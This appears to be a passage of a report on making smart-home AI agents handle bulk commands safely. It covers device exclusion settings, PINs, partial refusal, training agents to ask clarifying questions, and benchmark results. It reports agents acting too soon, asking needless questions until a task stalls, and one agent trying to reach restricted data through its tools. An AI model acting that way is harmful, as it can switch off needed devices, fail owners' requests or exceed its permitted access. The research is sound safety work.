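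*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) describes an informal trial of such a barrier. The researchers connected language-model agents to Home Assistant through a fixed set of tools that could not reach the operating system or the network settings. When they asked for information from the restricted area, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, but failed because the software enforced the limit. The researchers also left critical devices out of the trial home to reduce the risk.

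### X10 and Z-Wave

The idea is much older than language models. X10, a home-control system from the 1970s, sends commands through the house's electrical wiring to modules that sit between the socket and the appliance. Each module has an address made of a letter and a number, and a bulk command goes to every module with the same letter. According to X10's introduction to the system, lamp modules respond to "All Lights On", while appliance modules ignore it. Buying an appliance module for a coffee pot therefore kept the pot safe from "All Lights On", even if the owner never thought about bulk commands.

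*Interface Communication Protocol* (1996), a technical description of the link between X10 and a computer, lists "All Lights On", "All Lights Off" and "All Units Off", but no "All Units On", so no single command it lists could start every appliance in a house. It doesn't explain the omission. The designers may have run out of space, because the code has room for only sixteen commands and all sixteen are in use.

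The company also relied on warnings. In the manual for a telephone-operated controller, X10 told users not to use an appliance module for anything dangerous to turn on remotely while unattended, such as a portable heater. The same manual gave the module's electrical rating "for heaters, coffee pots etc." Because the module could carry a heater's current, only the owner's memory of the warning prevented a heater from being connected to it.

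X10's protection mostly applied to turning devices on. "All Units Off" is not limited to lights, so it could also shut off a freezer or an oxygen concentrator on an appliance module. The designers seem to have worried much more about machines starting in an empty house than about machines stopping.

The Z-Wave radio system dealt with both. The Z-Wave Alliance's *Z-Wave Application Command Class Specification* (2021) describes a feature called All Switch, which gives each device a setting for how it responds to "all on" and "all off". The examples in the table come from the example home, assuming each device had its own Z-Wave switch.

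| Setting | Responds to "all on" | Responds to "all off" | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0x00 | No | No | Garage door, security camera |
| 0x01 | No | Yes | Space heater, oven |
| 0x02 | Yes | No | Freezer, aquarium pump, oxygen concentrator |
| 0xFF | Yes | Yes | Bedside lamp, television |

This works better than a list with only "included" and "excluded", which would force the owner to choose between a heater that "everything on" can start and a heater that "everything off" can't stop. Under setting 0x02, "all on" would also restart a freezer that someone had switched off by mistake.

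The setting was also rightly kept on the device. The specification prohibited the device from reacting to a bulk command that its setting ruled out, so a controller could not override the exclusion by mistakenly sending "all off" again. The device still responded to commands addressed to it alone. The weakness was the factory setting, which the manufacturer chose, presumably without knowing what the owner would plug in.

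The Z-Wave Alliance made All Switch obsolete in April 2017 and barred new products from supporting it. Insteon's makers removed "All On" from many devices around the same time because it often activated by accident. The Z-Wave specification mentions no such problem and only instructs controllers to use a newer secure multicast, which sends one message to a chosen group of devices. Silicon Labs' *Z-Wave Control Application Basics* explains that a multicast command with the value 0 turns off every switch in the group, even if the group includes both simple switches and dimmers.

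The change moved control over "all off" from the device to the controller. A newer switch has no All Switch setting to make it ignore the command, so whether the freezer stays on depends on which group the controller puts it in. Devices must not reply to a multicast message, so the controller has to check each one separately to confirm the result.

Google's voice assistant sends each light its own instruction, so an All Switch setting never blocked it, as the owner of the outdoor switches described in *Google Assistant* learned.

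### Exposure settings

Most of the protection in today's homes comes from limiting which devices an assistant can control. Home Assistant lets the owner set this separately for Assist, Google Assistant and Alexa. A household could hide an oxygen concentrator from all three and still have Home Assistant monitor its plug and send an alert if the machine stops, which is better than leaving it off the system entirely.

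Home Assistant says that owners choose whether to expose each device to Assist. But if they set up the link to Google by hand, every device of a supported type is exposed unless they change the settings, according to its guide *Google Assistant*. They can limit the link to certain types or exclude individual devices. Smart plugs usually count as switches, though, so an owner who exposes switches to control a lamp also exposes a freezer on a smart plug.

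The same guide includes an automation that reports each new device to Google as soon as it appears. If an owner combined it with the default settings, Google could gain control of a newly installed freezer plug without anyone deciding that it should.

Exposure lists can also have gaps. According to a reply in the discussion about outdoor switches, SmartThings let users share devices with Google one at a time, but they had to share either all their scenes and routines or none. A heater that the owner had left off the list could still start if it belonged to a shared scene, and "turn everything on" can run scenes as well as devices.

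The list may not restrict every agent in the house either. Home Assistant's standard connection for language models only reaches exposed devices. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez found that connection too limited, so they used one that gave their agents something closer to a privileged user's access. They wrote their own restrictions to replace the ones they had bypassed, but a hobbyist who quickly set up the same kind of access might not.

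Hiding a device from the assistant also blocks useful commands to it. In *Exclude GE ZWave From All on/off*, an owner wanted to exclude one switch from Google Home commands that included "everything", but got only workarounds. The most practical was a routine, triggered by a set phrase, that left the switch out.

### PINs for locks and garage doors

An owner who wants to open the garage by voice can protect it with a PIN instead of hiding it from the assistant. Google's *Secondary User Verification* describes the steps. Google sends the instruction to the device maker's service, which replies that it needs a PIN. Google Assistant asks the person speaking for the code and sends the instruction again with the code attached. The maker's service checks the code before acting.

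Google requires makers to do this for unlocking a lock, disarming an alarm, switching a camera on or off, and moving a door, garage door, gate or window. It also requires a PIN for rebooting a router. Amazon is stricter about locks at first. Alexa cannot unlock a door until someone enables the feature in the app, according to Amazon's developer documentation, last updated in September 2026.

Whether a bulk command still requires a PIN depends on the product. Alarm.com, a home-security company, says in *Alexa echo Scenes* that Alexa asks for the PIN before running a scene that unlocks a door, opens a garage or disarms the alarm. Google's documentation has no example of a bulk command that includes a protected device, but the PIN should still apply, because the maker's service asks for it when the instruction arrives, however the original request was worded. The lamps and the television need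 not wait for the PIN, because Google's format lets a service report a separate result for each device.

The answer is less clear with other products. The lock maker Schlage (2023) tells customers that they can include unlocking in an Alexa routine, but doesn't mention whether the routine asks for a PIN. Alexa let the owner of another brand's lock build a routine to lock the door but not to unlock it, because a routine could not supply the code. Another owner had set a PIN for a garage door, but Alexa stopped asking for it after the owner replaced the link between the door and Alexa, because the protection was part of the old link.

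"Turn everything off" could therefore unlock a front door through Assist, but it could not unlock the same door through Google unless the speaker gives a PIN. Home Assistant's rules don't require a PIN to close a garage door through Google, so a bulk "off" could still close it on a car.

A more serious limitation of PINs is that Google's list of protected actions is mostly meant to keep intruders out, and it omits the freezer, the aquarium pump, the space heater, the oven and the concentrator. Makers may add a PIN or a yes-or-no check to any device, and Google suggests requiring one for a camera but not for a light. A smart plug maker can't follow that advice, because the same plug may power a lamp in one home and a concentrator in another. Homey's *Enable PIN Protected Devices for Google Assistant* lets the owner choose the protected devices from a list.

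A correct PIN also shows only that the speaker knows the code, not that they remember what they are about to switch off. In Google's example, the assistant responds to a request to unlock the door with "Can I have your security code?" If it asked the same question after "turn everything off", the speaker couldn't tell which of ten devices it was about, and an owner who had forgotten the camera might recite the code out of habit. A yes-or-no check can be more informative, because Google lets it include the setting about to change, such as an air conditioner's temperature.

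People also get tired of codes. In *Disable pin requirement for Google Assistant 'secure devices'*, an owner asked Home Assistant to drop the PIN for a garage door and complained that paying subscribers seemed able to disable the requirement. Anyone in the room can overhear a spoken code, and Schlage advises people to change theirs regularly. An owner who had to say a code every night to turn off the lamps would probably remove it within a week, so PINs suit devices that people rarely switch.

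### Refusing the whole command or one device

Refusal is stricter than a PIN because nothing the speaker says will change the result. The agent can refuse the whole command, or refuse only for particular devices and carry out the rest. These options have very different expected losses. The table totals them for the lamp, heater, freezer, camera and concentrator, using the same invented values as the earlier calculation about when to ask.

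| Response to "turn everything off" | Switched off | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Obey literally | All five | About 98,200 |
| Refuse the whole command | None | About 461 |
| Refuse for the freezer, camera and concentrator | Lamp and heater | About 10 |

Refusing the whole command is far better than stopping the concentrator, but about 45 times worse than refusing for only three devices. Nearly all the difference comes from the heater, which stays on all night. The real loss may be smaller, because a speaker who hears "I can't turn everything off" can go and check the heater, unless they have already left the house. In the full example home, the oven would also stay on and the garage door would stay open.

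Refusing the whole command makes sense when almost any switch could do harm, as in a gas leak. It also suits "turn everything on", which few people need and which, in the example home, would start the oven and the heater and open the garage. In the discussion about the child who said it to a Google speaker, others suggested an automation that recognises the phrase and replies with a refusal. The household loses almost nothing this way, but the automation may miss other wordings, as happened to the parent who tried to redirect "turn on all the lights".

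When a bulk "off" command includes devices that are dangerous to turn off, the agent should usually leave those on and turn off the rest. It might skip an oxygen concentrator in a bulk command but obey "turn off the oxygen concentrator", or it might never turn the machine off by voice. The second rule is safer when the person using the machine is asleep in another room, but much worse for someone who relies on voice control because they can't easily get out of bed to reach the switches. A sensible compromise for that person's household is to accept "on" from anyone but "off" only from the person who uses the machine. If the assistant can't recognise that person, the concentrator should only be turned off at the machine itself.

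Refusals can cause harm in an emergency too, because an agent that won't turn off the concentrator leaves it running even when it is the source of a burning smell.

### What the lists leave out

An exclusion list protects only the devices someone has added to it, and people can easily forget to add smart plugs. The owners who used theirs only as power meters had no reason to look for a setting about voice commands. A power strip is a bigger problem because one switch can control several appliances. The engineer whose fish died would have had to exclude the strip to protect the filter, and would then have lost voice control of the light.

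Large smart homes make it hard to keep track of which devices a voice assistant can control. In *YAML configuration for exposed entities to local voice assistant*, Linwood described a system with more than 1,100 active entities, Home Assistant's term for the individual controls and readings that devices provide. Linwood kept adding more and struggled to keep the lists of entities exposed to Google and Assist correct. One of the Z-Wave door locks was exposed to Assist and the other was not, though Linwood had expected both to be excluded for security.

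Other owners found that Assist exposed devices they had not chosen. *Programmatically manage exposed entities for Assist/Ollama (WebSocket API)* reports over 300 entities exposed by default. In *Assist*, a request to stop new devices from being added automatically, another user suggested switching the system off and editing a hidden file. These posts may describe older versions of the software, and they conflict with Home Assistant's account of exposure as opt-in. But an owner who trusted that account would not have checked whether a lock was exposed.

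A much larger list failed in Texas in February 2021. During a severe winter storm, the grid operator ordered utilities to cut power to some customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. Utilities try to spare customers on their lists of critical sites. A joint report in November 2021 by FERC, the US federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the grid, found that the cuts reached natural gas facilities that were not registered as critical. Some power stations depended on that gas, so cutting off the facilities worsened the electricity shortage. The gas companies knew what their sites did, but the utilities decided which lines to cut. The same split can occur in a household when one person depends on the concentrator and another has the app with the exclusion list.

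Owners can instead list the devices that a bulk command may switch. One of the replies about outdoor lights suggested a scene, started by the phrase "Good night", that contained only the lights the owner wanted off. Anything the owner forgot to list would stay as it was, which protects a new freezer but leaves a new heater running. The owner should list individual devices rather than rooms. Home Assistant's action for turning things off accepts whole rooms as targets, so a command aimed at "the garage" could switch off a freezer plug that someone adds there later.

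### Asking about a device when someone installs it

The best solution to the problem of incomplete lists is for the agent to help the owner write them. When a new plug appears, the agent can ask what it powers and whether anyone would be harmed if it went off. The person who has just connected it is awake, probably standing next to it, and knows the answer, so the agent gets a much more reliable reply than it would at bedtime. It can then propose a setting like one of Z-Wave's four, such as "I'll leave the freezer on when you turn everything off."

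The agent can also use electricity readings, which many smart plugs provide, to look for signs that the owner has forgotten or misnamed a device. A freezer tends to draw power in bursts day and night as its compressor starts and stops, while a space heater draws far more than a lamp. The readings might not distinguish an oxygen concentrator from a fan or dehumidifier that also runs for hours, so the agent should use them to decide what to ask about, not to conclude that a plug is harmless.

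Until someone answers, the agent needs a rule for unlabelled plugs, and leaving them on is not always right. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a plug feeds a heater and a one-in-a-thousand chance that it feeds the concentrator. With the earlier values, leaving the plug on has an expected loss of 90 from the heater alone, and switching it off has an expected loss of 98 from the concentrator. These losses are nearly equal, so the right rule depends on whether anyone in the home uses electrical medical equipment. The agent can ask this when the owner first sets it up. If the answer is yes, bulk commands should not affect any unlabelled plug.

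Asking what a smart plug powers at installation does not help if someone moves the plug later. A household might buy one for a fan in July and use it for an oxygen concentrator in November, and the inventory would still list a fan. If the plug's electricity use changes, the agent could exclude it from bulk commands and ask again what it powers. A machine that someone needs in order to breathe is safer on a plain wall socket, or on a plug with monitoring but no remote switch.

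## Whether agents can learn when a question is worth asking

An agent that asks about each new plug still has to decide, for each command, which other questions are worth the interruption. An agent with good estimates can use the expected-cost rule to decide, but language models learn mainly to answer questions, not to judge when to ask them. In 2026, several research groups tried to train or prompt models to ask selectively. Their methods make models better at spotting ambiguity, but most of the methods give a mistake with a lamp the same weight as a mistake with a freezer.

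### Rewarding a question for what its answer reveals

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a way to train a model to ask about vague queries. A user might ask for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists one figure for 2018 and another for 2019. The model can think, ask or answer. During training, GPT-4o plays the user and is given the intended year.

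The model tries several responses to each query, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has three parts:

- The final answer earns up to 1 point, depending on how closely its words match the right answer.
- Each question earns points if the reply helps. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the right answer with the reply and without it. The gain is log P(with reply) − log P(without reply), limited to between −0.5 and 2 and multiplied by 0.3.
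- Asking about an ambiguous query earns 0.3. Failing to ask about one, or asking about a clear query, loses 0.3.

Suppose the reply "2019" raises the copy's probability of the right answer from 20% to 80%. The gain in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the reward for the question is 0.42. Users tend to respond to a question like "Could you provide more context?" by repeating their query, so its reward is almost zero.

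The table shows how a small 7-billion-parameter model performed on 1,952 queries about financial reports, and what happened when the researchers removed parts of the score.

| Training | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |
| No bonus for asking at the right time | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| No reward for helpful replies | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
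| Neither | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |

The bonus mainly taught the model when to ask, and the reward for helpful replies taught it what to ask. Prompting was a poor substitute for this training: given the choice, an untrained model asked questions about 41% of clear queries and only 33% of ambiguous ones.

Even the trained model asked too often. Only about 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates roughly six in ten of its questions were unnecessary. The same training worked much better on Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous queries and 3.1% of clear ones.

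The method also depends on a user who gives sensible answers. When a weaker model played the user, its replies matched the intended meaning in only one of the eight cases Li and colleagues checked by hand, and the trained model asked about just 46.2% of ambiguous queries. A home agent trained on replies from half-asleep owners might learn that good questions don't help.

*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* applies a similar reward to agents that use tools, which is closer to device control. A small model, the clarifier, watches another model handle customer requests for a simulated shop or airline. After each tool call, the clarifier either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is the change in the probability it gives to the customer's true goal, averaged over the words that describe the goal:

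reward = average log P(goal, given the question and answer) − average log P(goal beforehand)

The clarifier scores zero if it asks nothing, and can score below zero if it asks a distracting question. The simulated customer reveals information only in reply to a specific question, so that the clarifier can't score well by asking vague ones.

Across five agents, the trained clarifier raised the average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. With a larger, untrained clarifier, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the average was 23.0%. In a test with one agent, a clarifier trained without subtracting the earlier probability lowered the success rate from 15.4% to 12.8%, presumably because it got credit for goals that were already obvious.

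The clarifier considers a question only after the tool call, which can be too late for devices. In the paper's shopping example, the call fails because a detail is missing, and the clarifier can tell from the failure what to ask. But a call that switches off the wrong machine, such as a freezer, usually succeeds, so the freezer is already off and there is no failure to prompt a question. A home agent could avoid this by first making a call that only lists the devices a command would affect.

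### Vague requests and uncertain actions

An agent may be unsure because the request is vague or because the action is difficult. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates the two by prompting alone. At each step, the model rates how incomplete the request is. A 0 means the request has only one correct interpretation, 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference, and 1 means critical details are missing. The model then chooses an action and separately rates its confidence that the action will help. If the request's rating is 0.5 or higher, the model must ask the user for clarification.

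Matsnev tested five models on online shopping and on household chores described in text, after making half the tasks vague (e.g. "put a mug somewhere"). Models were scored with F1, which penalises both needless questions and missed ones. On the chores, the average F1 score was 0.68, compared with 0.39 for models that gave a single confidence rating.

The same threshold produced very different behaviour in different models. Of the requests GPT-5.1 asked about, 94% were vague, but it failed to ask about roughly half of the vague requests. DeepSeek-v3.2 asked about 93% of the vague requests, but 41% of the requests it asked about were clear. All the models were overconfident about their actions. The extra ratings may also have distracted them, since the average success rate across all the tests fell from 28.6% with one rating to 27.0% with two.

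Matsnev's rule requires the agent to ask when a request is vague, but not when it can't identify the device, even though the second case can be more dangerous at home. For example, "Turn off the fan" is a clear request even when the agent can't tell which plug powers the fan.

A vague request doesn't always need a question. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose that an agent should act if one action is acceptable under every plausible interpretation, and ask only if the interpretations call for different actions. For example, an agent can leave the freezer on without asking, because it should stay on both at bedtime and after a film. The models in their tests often intervened even though a suitable action was available.

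### Questions people can answer in time

A question is only worth asking if the user can answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took this into account when they trained CLARITI, a model that asks about software bugs before a coding agent starts work. They first removed different kinds of information from bug reports and estimated how much each kind affected the agent's chance of fixing the bug. Details of the error seemed to matter most, though the estimates were uncertain.

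CLARITI's reward gives equal weight to four properties of a question: it doesn't ask for information already in the report, it isn't generic or repetitive, the user can answer it, and it concerns the information that most affects success. The table shows the results for 250 incomplete bug reports, with a simulated user answering the questions.

| Who asked the questions | Bugs fixed | Average number of questions |
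|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.80% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the report was complete | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more bugs than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. When it was trained without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, barely better than not asking at all.

CLARITI asks its questions before the agent does anything, and an agent controlling devices should do the same. Its emphasis on answerable questions also applies to devices, since a visitor is unlikely to know what a particular plug powers. How it weights each kind of information does not apply, because the weights reflect how often missing information leads to a failed repair, and every failed repair counts the same.

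*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* measures how quickly missing information loses its value. The researchers gave agents incomplete instructions in over 6,000 runs, usually supplying the missing detail partway through the task. The table shows how often agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on one set of tool-using tasks.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% of the task | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Known from the start |
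|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| An input, such as the data source | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

On coding tasks, agents given the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for agents never given it. The paper's summary therefore overstates the harm of late clarification when it describes any clarification after the midpoint as worse than none.

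Models were poor at deciding for themselves when to ask questions. In 300 sessions of simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may do better.

How long an agent can wait for an answer about a device depends on how soon harm could occur, not on how much of the task is complete. It may have a day for the freezer but only seconds for the garage door.

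### Counting mistakes or weighing harm

None of CIGAsk, Matsnev's prompt, CLARITI and the information-gain clarifier takes into account how much harm a mistake does. CIGAsk and the clarifier reward progress towards the right answer or goal, Matsnev's prompt uses the same threshold for every task, and CLARITI counts successful repairs. Leaving out harm is reasonable for financial tables, but it can produce a bad policy in a home.

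Suppose an agent estimates a 60% chance that the speaker meant to include a device, and asking a question has a loss of 0.5. An agent that only counts mistakes gives every error a loss of 1. Its expected loss is 0.4 for switching the device off and 0.6 for leaving it on, so it switches the device off without asking. The table compares this agent with one that uses the invented losses from the earlier calculation.

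| Device | Expected loss if switched off | Expected loss if left on | Loss from asking | Agent that counts mistakes | Agent that weighs harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside lamp | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | Switches off | Switches off |
| Freezer at bedtime | 80 | 0.12 | 0.5 | Switches off | Leaves on |
| Freezer in a holiday flat closing for winter | 80 | 12 | 0.5 | Switches off | Asks |

Changing the penalty for asking a question doesn't fix this. The agent that counts mistakes asks about both the lamp and the freezer if the penalty is below 0.4, and about neither if it is above 0.4. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't help either, since a reliable answer raises the agent's confidence by the same amount for both devices.

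A more accurate agent would make fewer mistakes of either kind, but a high average score can hide the harmful ones. If one command in a hundred involves a freezer, an agent that gets only those commands wrong still scores 99%.

Some researchers do weigh harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) trains agents on simulated patients whose condition is hidden. The agent can ask about one clinical finding at a time or make a final decision, and its reward is:

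reward = U(condition, decision) − 0.03 × number of questions

The researchers set the values of U by hand, so a decision that suits a low-risk patient can score badly for a high-risk one. A decision worth 0.90 scores 0.81 after three questions. A developer could train a home agent the same way, using values for each device and action instead of the medical ones.

*CATWAY* (2026) uses a similar table of penalties to decide whether a robot should act, ask or refuse. In its example, when a command could be either clear or ambiguous, the robot acts if the chance of ambiguity is below about 17%. The threshold drops to about 5% when the command could be either clear or unsafe.

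Even an agent that minimises average harm may take more risk than its owner wants. In an example from *TAP* (2026), acting at once has a 10% chance of losing 1.5 points, an average loss of 0.15, while checking first always costs 0.3. On average, acting is better. For a user who especially wants to avoid large losses, the paper replaces the average loss with:

loss = (1/κ) × ln(1 − p + p × e^(κΔ))

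Here p is the chance of harm, Δ is its size and κ is how strongly the user dislikes risk. With κ = 2, the loss from acting is about 0.53, so this user would prefer the agent to check first. People make a similar choice when they pay more for house insurance than they would lose on average without it.

Benchmarks could also take harm into account. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) scores models by regret, which is how much worse their choices turn out than those of a good fixed policy, so a serious mistake counts for more than a minor one. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs ambiguous tasks with similar ones in which the agent should act. A home benchmark could combine these ideas by pairing a command to turn off a lamp with the same command for a freezer.

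### When a guarantee is possible

None of these methods guarantees that an agent will avoid a disaster. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove when such a guarantee is possible. They show that an agent must in general keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, but that under a further assumption it can ask less and less often. Later papers sometimes give only half of this result. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, for example, cites only the need to keep asking at a steady rate.

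In their model, an agent faces a series of T situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole series is the product of the payoffs:

P(no catastrophe) = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus the agent's. As T grows, the agent's regret should fall to zero, and so should the share of situations in which it asks. The model assumes that:

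- the mentor follows a fixed policy, which need not be perfect;
- the agent never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers;
- similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor would do in a different situation, the payoff changes by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

These assumptions are not enough. For any agent that asks in a shrinking share of situations, the worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the mentor is perfectly safe while the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and sets the safe action in each one independently, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out the safe action in another. The agent asks too few questions to cover every section, so it has to guess in most of them, and the tiny risks from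 its wrong guesses add up.

Suppose a million commands are spread evenly over 10,000 sections. The agent learns the safe action in 1,000 sections and guesses wrongly half the time in the other 9,000, which makes 450,000 wrong guesses. If L is 1 and the situations lie on a line of length 1, each wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the commands is about 1 in 77,000.

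The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to belong to a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn when no mistake is catastrophic. Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that are not too concentrated in one place. Both dimensions measure how complicated a family's patterns can be.

The agent gives each candidate policy a weight. At occasional random times, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. The rest of the time, it picks a policy, favouring those with high weights, and checks whether the mentor has already taken the proposed action in a similar situation. If not, it asks. The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that, with this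 method, both regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks fall to zero.

The agent may take a very long time to become independent. If n numbers describe each situation, the limit on the number of questions over T commands grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million commands, the formula gives about 100,000 questions when n is 1 and about 720,000 when n is 10. A household that gives ten commands a day would take 274 years to reach a million.

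The algorithm never estimates how harmful a mistake would be. It asks about an unfamiliar lamp as readily as an unfamiliar concentrator, which is sensible if it knows nothing about the stakes but wasteful if it knows something. It is also designed only to avoid catastrophe, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will be useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also perform well when they can't undo some of their actions.

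An agent that assumes similar situations call for similar actions can make a mistake when someone moves a smart plug to another appliance, because the plug looks familiar and the agent doesn't ask.

The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. In the 2024 paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if it has no mentor who is almost always safe. If the only person at home who can answer is half asleep, that is a good reason not to give the agent control of the concentrator.

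## How current models do in simulated homes

Developers can't guarantee that an agent will never make a dangerous mistake, so they have to measure how often it does. Because testing with a real freezer or oxygen concentrator would be slow and risky, researchers build simulated homes, where software tracks every device and an agent can switch any of them without harm. Stronger models have since replaced most of the ones tested below. That makes the scores better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how well the best assistants of late 2026 would perform.

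### Acting and asking in homes of up to 135 devices

The broadest of these tests, *SMH-Bench* (June 2026), tested 13 models on 1,100 tasks. Half the tasks take place in small homes averaging five or six devices, 30% in homes averaging 35, and 20% in one large house with 31 rooms and 135 devices. Some tasks involve a single device, such as setting a water heater to 45 degrees. Others involve several devices, an ambiguous request, an automation, an earlier conversation, a remembered preference or a question about the home.

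A model passes a control task only if it puts every target device into the right state and leaves all the others as they were. A model that turned off the right lights but also the oven would fail. This rule suits bulk commands, where the main danger is doing too much.

Each model did the tasks in two ways. In the one-shot version, it received a full description of the home, including the state and functions of each device, and had to reply at once with a set of actions or a question. In the interactive version, it received only lists of rooms and devices, and used tools to look up details and switch things step by step. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest overall, with 83.5% in the one-shot version and 85.2% in the interactive one.

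Most models handled ambiguous requests, such as "The room is too dark", much better when they could inspect the home first. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on these rose from 72.7% to 92.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 61.3% to 91.3%. Only one of the 13 models, MiniMax-M2.7, got worse.

A likely explanation for the improvement is that looking things up makes a model consider the relevant devices before it decides whether to ask. Extra information can't be the cause, because the one-shot description already contained everything. In the interactive version, the model can check which lights are in the dark room and whether any are already on, rather than picking these facts out of a description of the whole house. Results for DeepSeek-V3.2 give this explanation some support. Turning off its step-by-step reasoning lowered its overall score by 18.3 points in the one-shot version but by only 7.3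 in the interactive one, so inspecting the home seems to partly replace that reasoning.

A model makes a "mode selection" error if it acts when it should have asked, or asks when it should have acted. The table shows how many of each error four models made in the one-shot version.

| Model | Acted when it should have asked | Asked when it should have acted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32 | 33 |
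| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25 | 60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 85 |

Sonnet mostly erred by acting too soon, whereas GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek mostly erred by asking needless questions. Those questions would annoy an owner every day, but acting too soon could turn off a freezer. The scoring treats the two errors as equally bad.

The paper lists no mode selection errors for the interactive version, which makes the improvement look more complete than it is. In that version, the model doesn't have to declare whether it is acting or asking, so a needless question can be counted as a missing action instead. In one task, a user wanted the stair and corridor lights to come on whenever sensors detected a person. The agent inspected the sensors, asked for confirmation because only some were available, and never created the automation.

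The next table shows how the size of the home affected success rates in the interactive version.

| Model | One device, small homes | One device, large house | Several devices, small homes | Several devices, large house | Ambiguous request, small homes | Ambiguous request, large house |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 93.3% | 95.2% | 74.0% | 98.7% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.7% | 90.0% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
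| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 93.3% | 88.8% | 64.0% | 92.0% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.7% | 83.3% | 80.8% | 14.0% | 98.7% | 63.3% |

A larger home made little difference to most models when the command was for one device, but it made commands for several devices much harder. An agent controlling one device only has to find it, while a command for a group, including a bulk command, requires it to check every candidate and leave out those that don't qualify. The large-house figures come from a single house, with 50 tasks for several devices and 30 for each of the other two kinds, so small differences between models mean little.

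The tasks closest to a bulk command are the 50 "Batch Operations", which apply one change to a whole set of devices, such as every light in the home. In another task, the agent must turn off the lights and stop the speakers except in rooms where someone is active. That is close to a sensible bedtime command, but the user states the exception, so the agent doesn't have to think of it. None of the paper's examples is "turn everything off". Its sample list of device types includes an oven and a lock, but no freezer, smart plug or medical machine.

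An agent can also run out of steps. In a task that allowed ten tool calls, a user wanted a reception room to feel warm and welcoming. The agent found four lights, used six more calls to inspect devices one at a time, and adjusted only one light before reaching the limit. If an agent handled "turn everything off" this way, a heater might stay on only because it came late in the list.

### Lists of commands and impossible requests

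Models in 2025 found it hard to carry out part of a command and reject the rest. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each, and more than 170,000 instructions written with help from GPT-3.5. Some instructions are valid, some name a device or function that the home doesn't have, and some mix both kinds of request. A model succeeds on an instruction only if it gets every part right. The table gives success rates for two of the 13 models, with and without four worked examples in the prompt.

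| Instruction | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, with examples | o3-mini, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| One valid request | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| One invalid request | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Several valid requests | 14% | 46% | 58% |
| Several invalid requests | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| A mixture | 2% | 23% | 38% |

Both models are now old, and the gain from four examples shows how much of the early failure came from the prompt. The low scores on mixed instructions mostly reflect small errors adding up. o3-mini had an F1 score of 85.6% on the individual requests in these instructions. The average mixed instruction had 6.2 requests, and if each had an independent 85.6% chance of success, the whole instruction would succeed 38% of the time. The same calculation gives 23% for GPT-4o. Both figures match the actual results, though the close match may be partly luck because F1 is not exactly the chance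 of getting a request right.

Li and colleagues made their longer instructions by joining randomly chosen requests, each of which names its device. Errors on a real bulk command such as "turn everything off" would probably be less independent, because one misjudgement about what "everything" covers can affect several devices at once.

The mixtures are a fair test of partial execution in that the model has to do some things and decline others, but it declines them because they are impossible rather than dangerous.

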